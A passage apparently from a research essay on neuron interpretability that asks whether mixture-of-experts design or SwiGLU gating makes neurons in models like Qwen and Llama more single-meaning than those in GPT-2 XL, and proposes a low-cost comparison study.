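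For Qwen3.6, the mixture-of-experts design is another possible cause. *The Expert Strikes Back*, a study of twelve models, found that units in such models tend to respond to one concept at a time, and more so when the model uses fewer experts at once. But Cammarata reports roughly similar results for dense models and mixtures of experts, and Qwen3-32B is a dense model, so the design is probably not the whole explanation.

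Gating could still help by giving each neuron two poles with strong activations. A GELU neuron has only one, so if it must respond strongly to both the east and the west coast, the two meanings share that pole. A SwiGLU neuron can put them on opposite poles, each with a simple description. Llama has about 917,000 poles, three times the number of neurons in GPT-2 XL, so it has more room to keep meanings separate. But if 90% of poles have a single meaning and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have a single meaning on each pole, and many of those neurons have two different meanings. Part of the advantage therefore comes from counting poles instead of neurons.

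Researchers could separate some of these causes cheaply by running the same procedure on both kinds of model. Choi and colleagues spent about $0.046 per neuron, so describing 1,000 neurons would cost about $46. The predictor would have to be one that had not been trained on either model's neurons, since one fine-tuned on Llama would give Llama an advantage. No published study seems to have done this for GPT-2 XL and a SwiGLU model, or for two models that differ only in their activation function.
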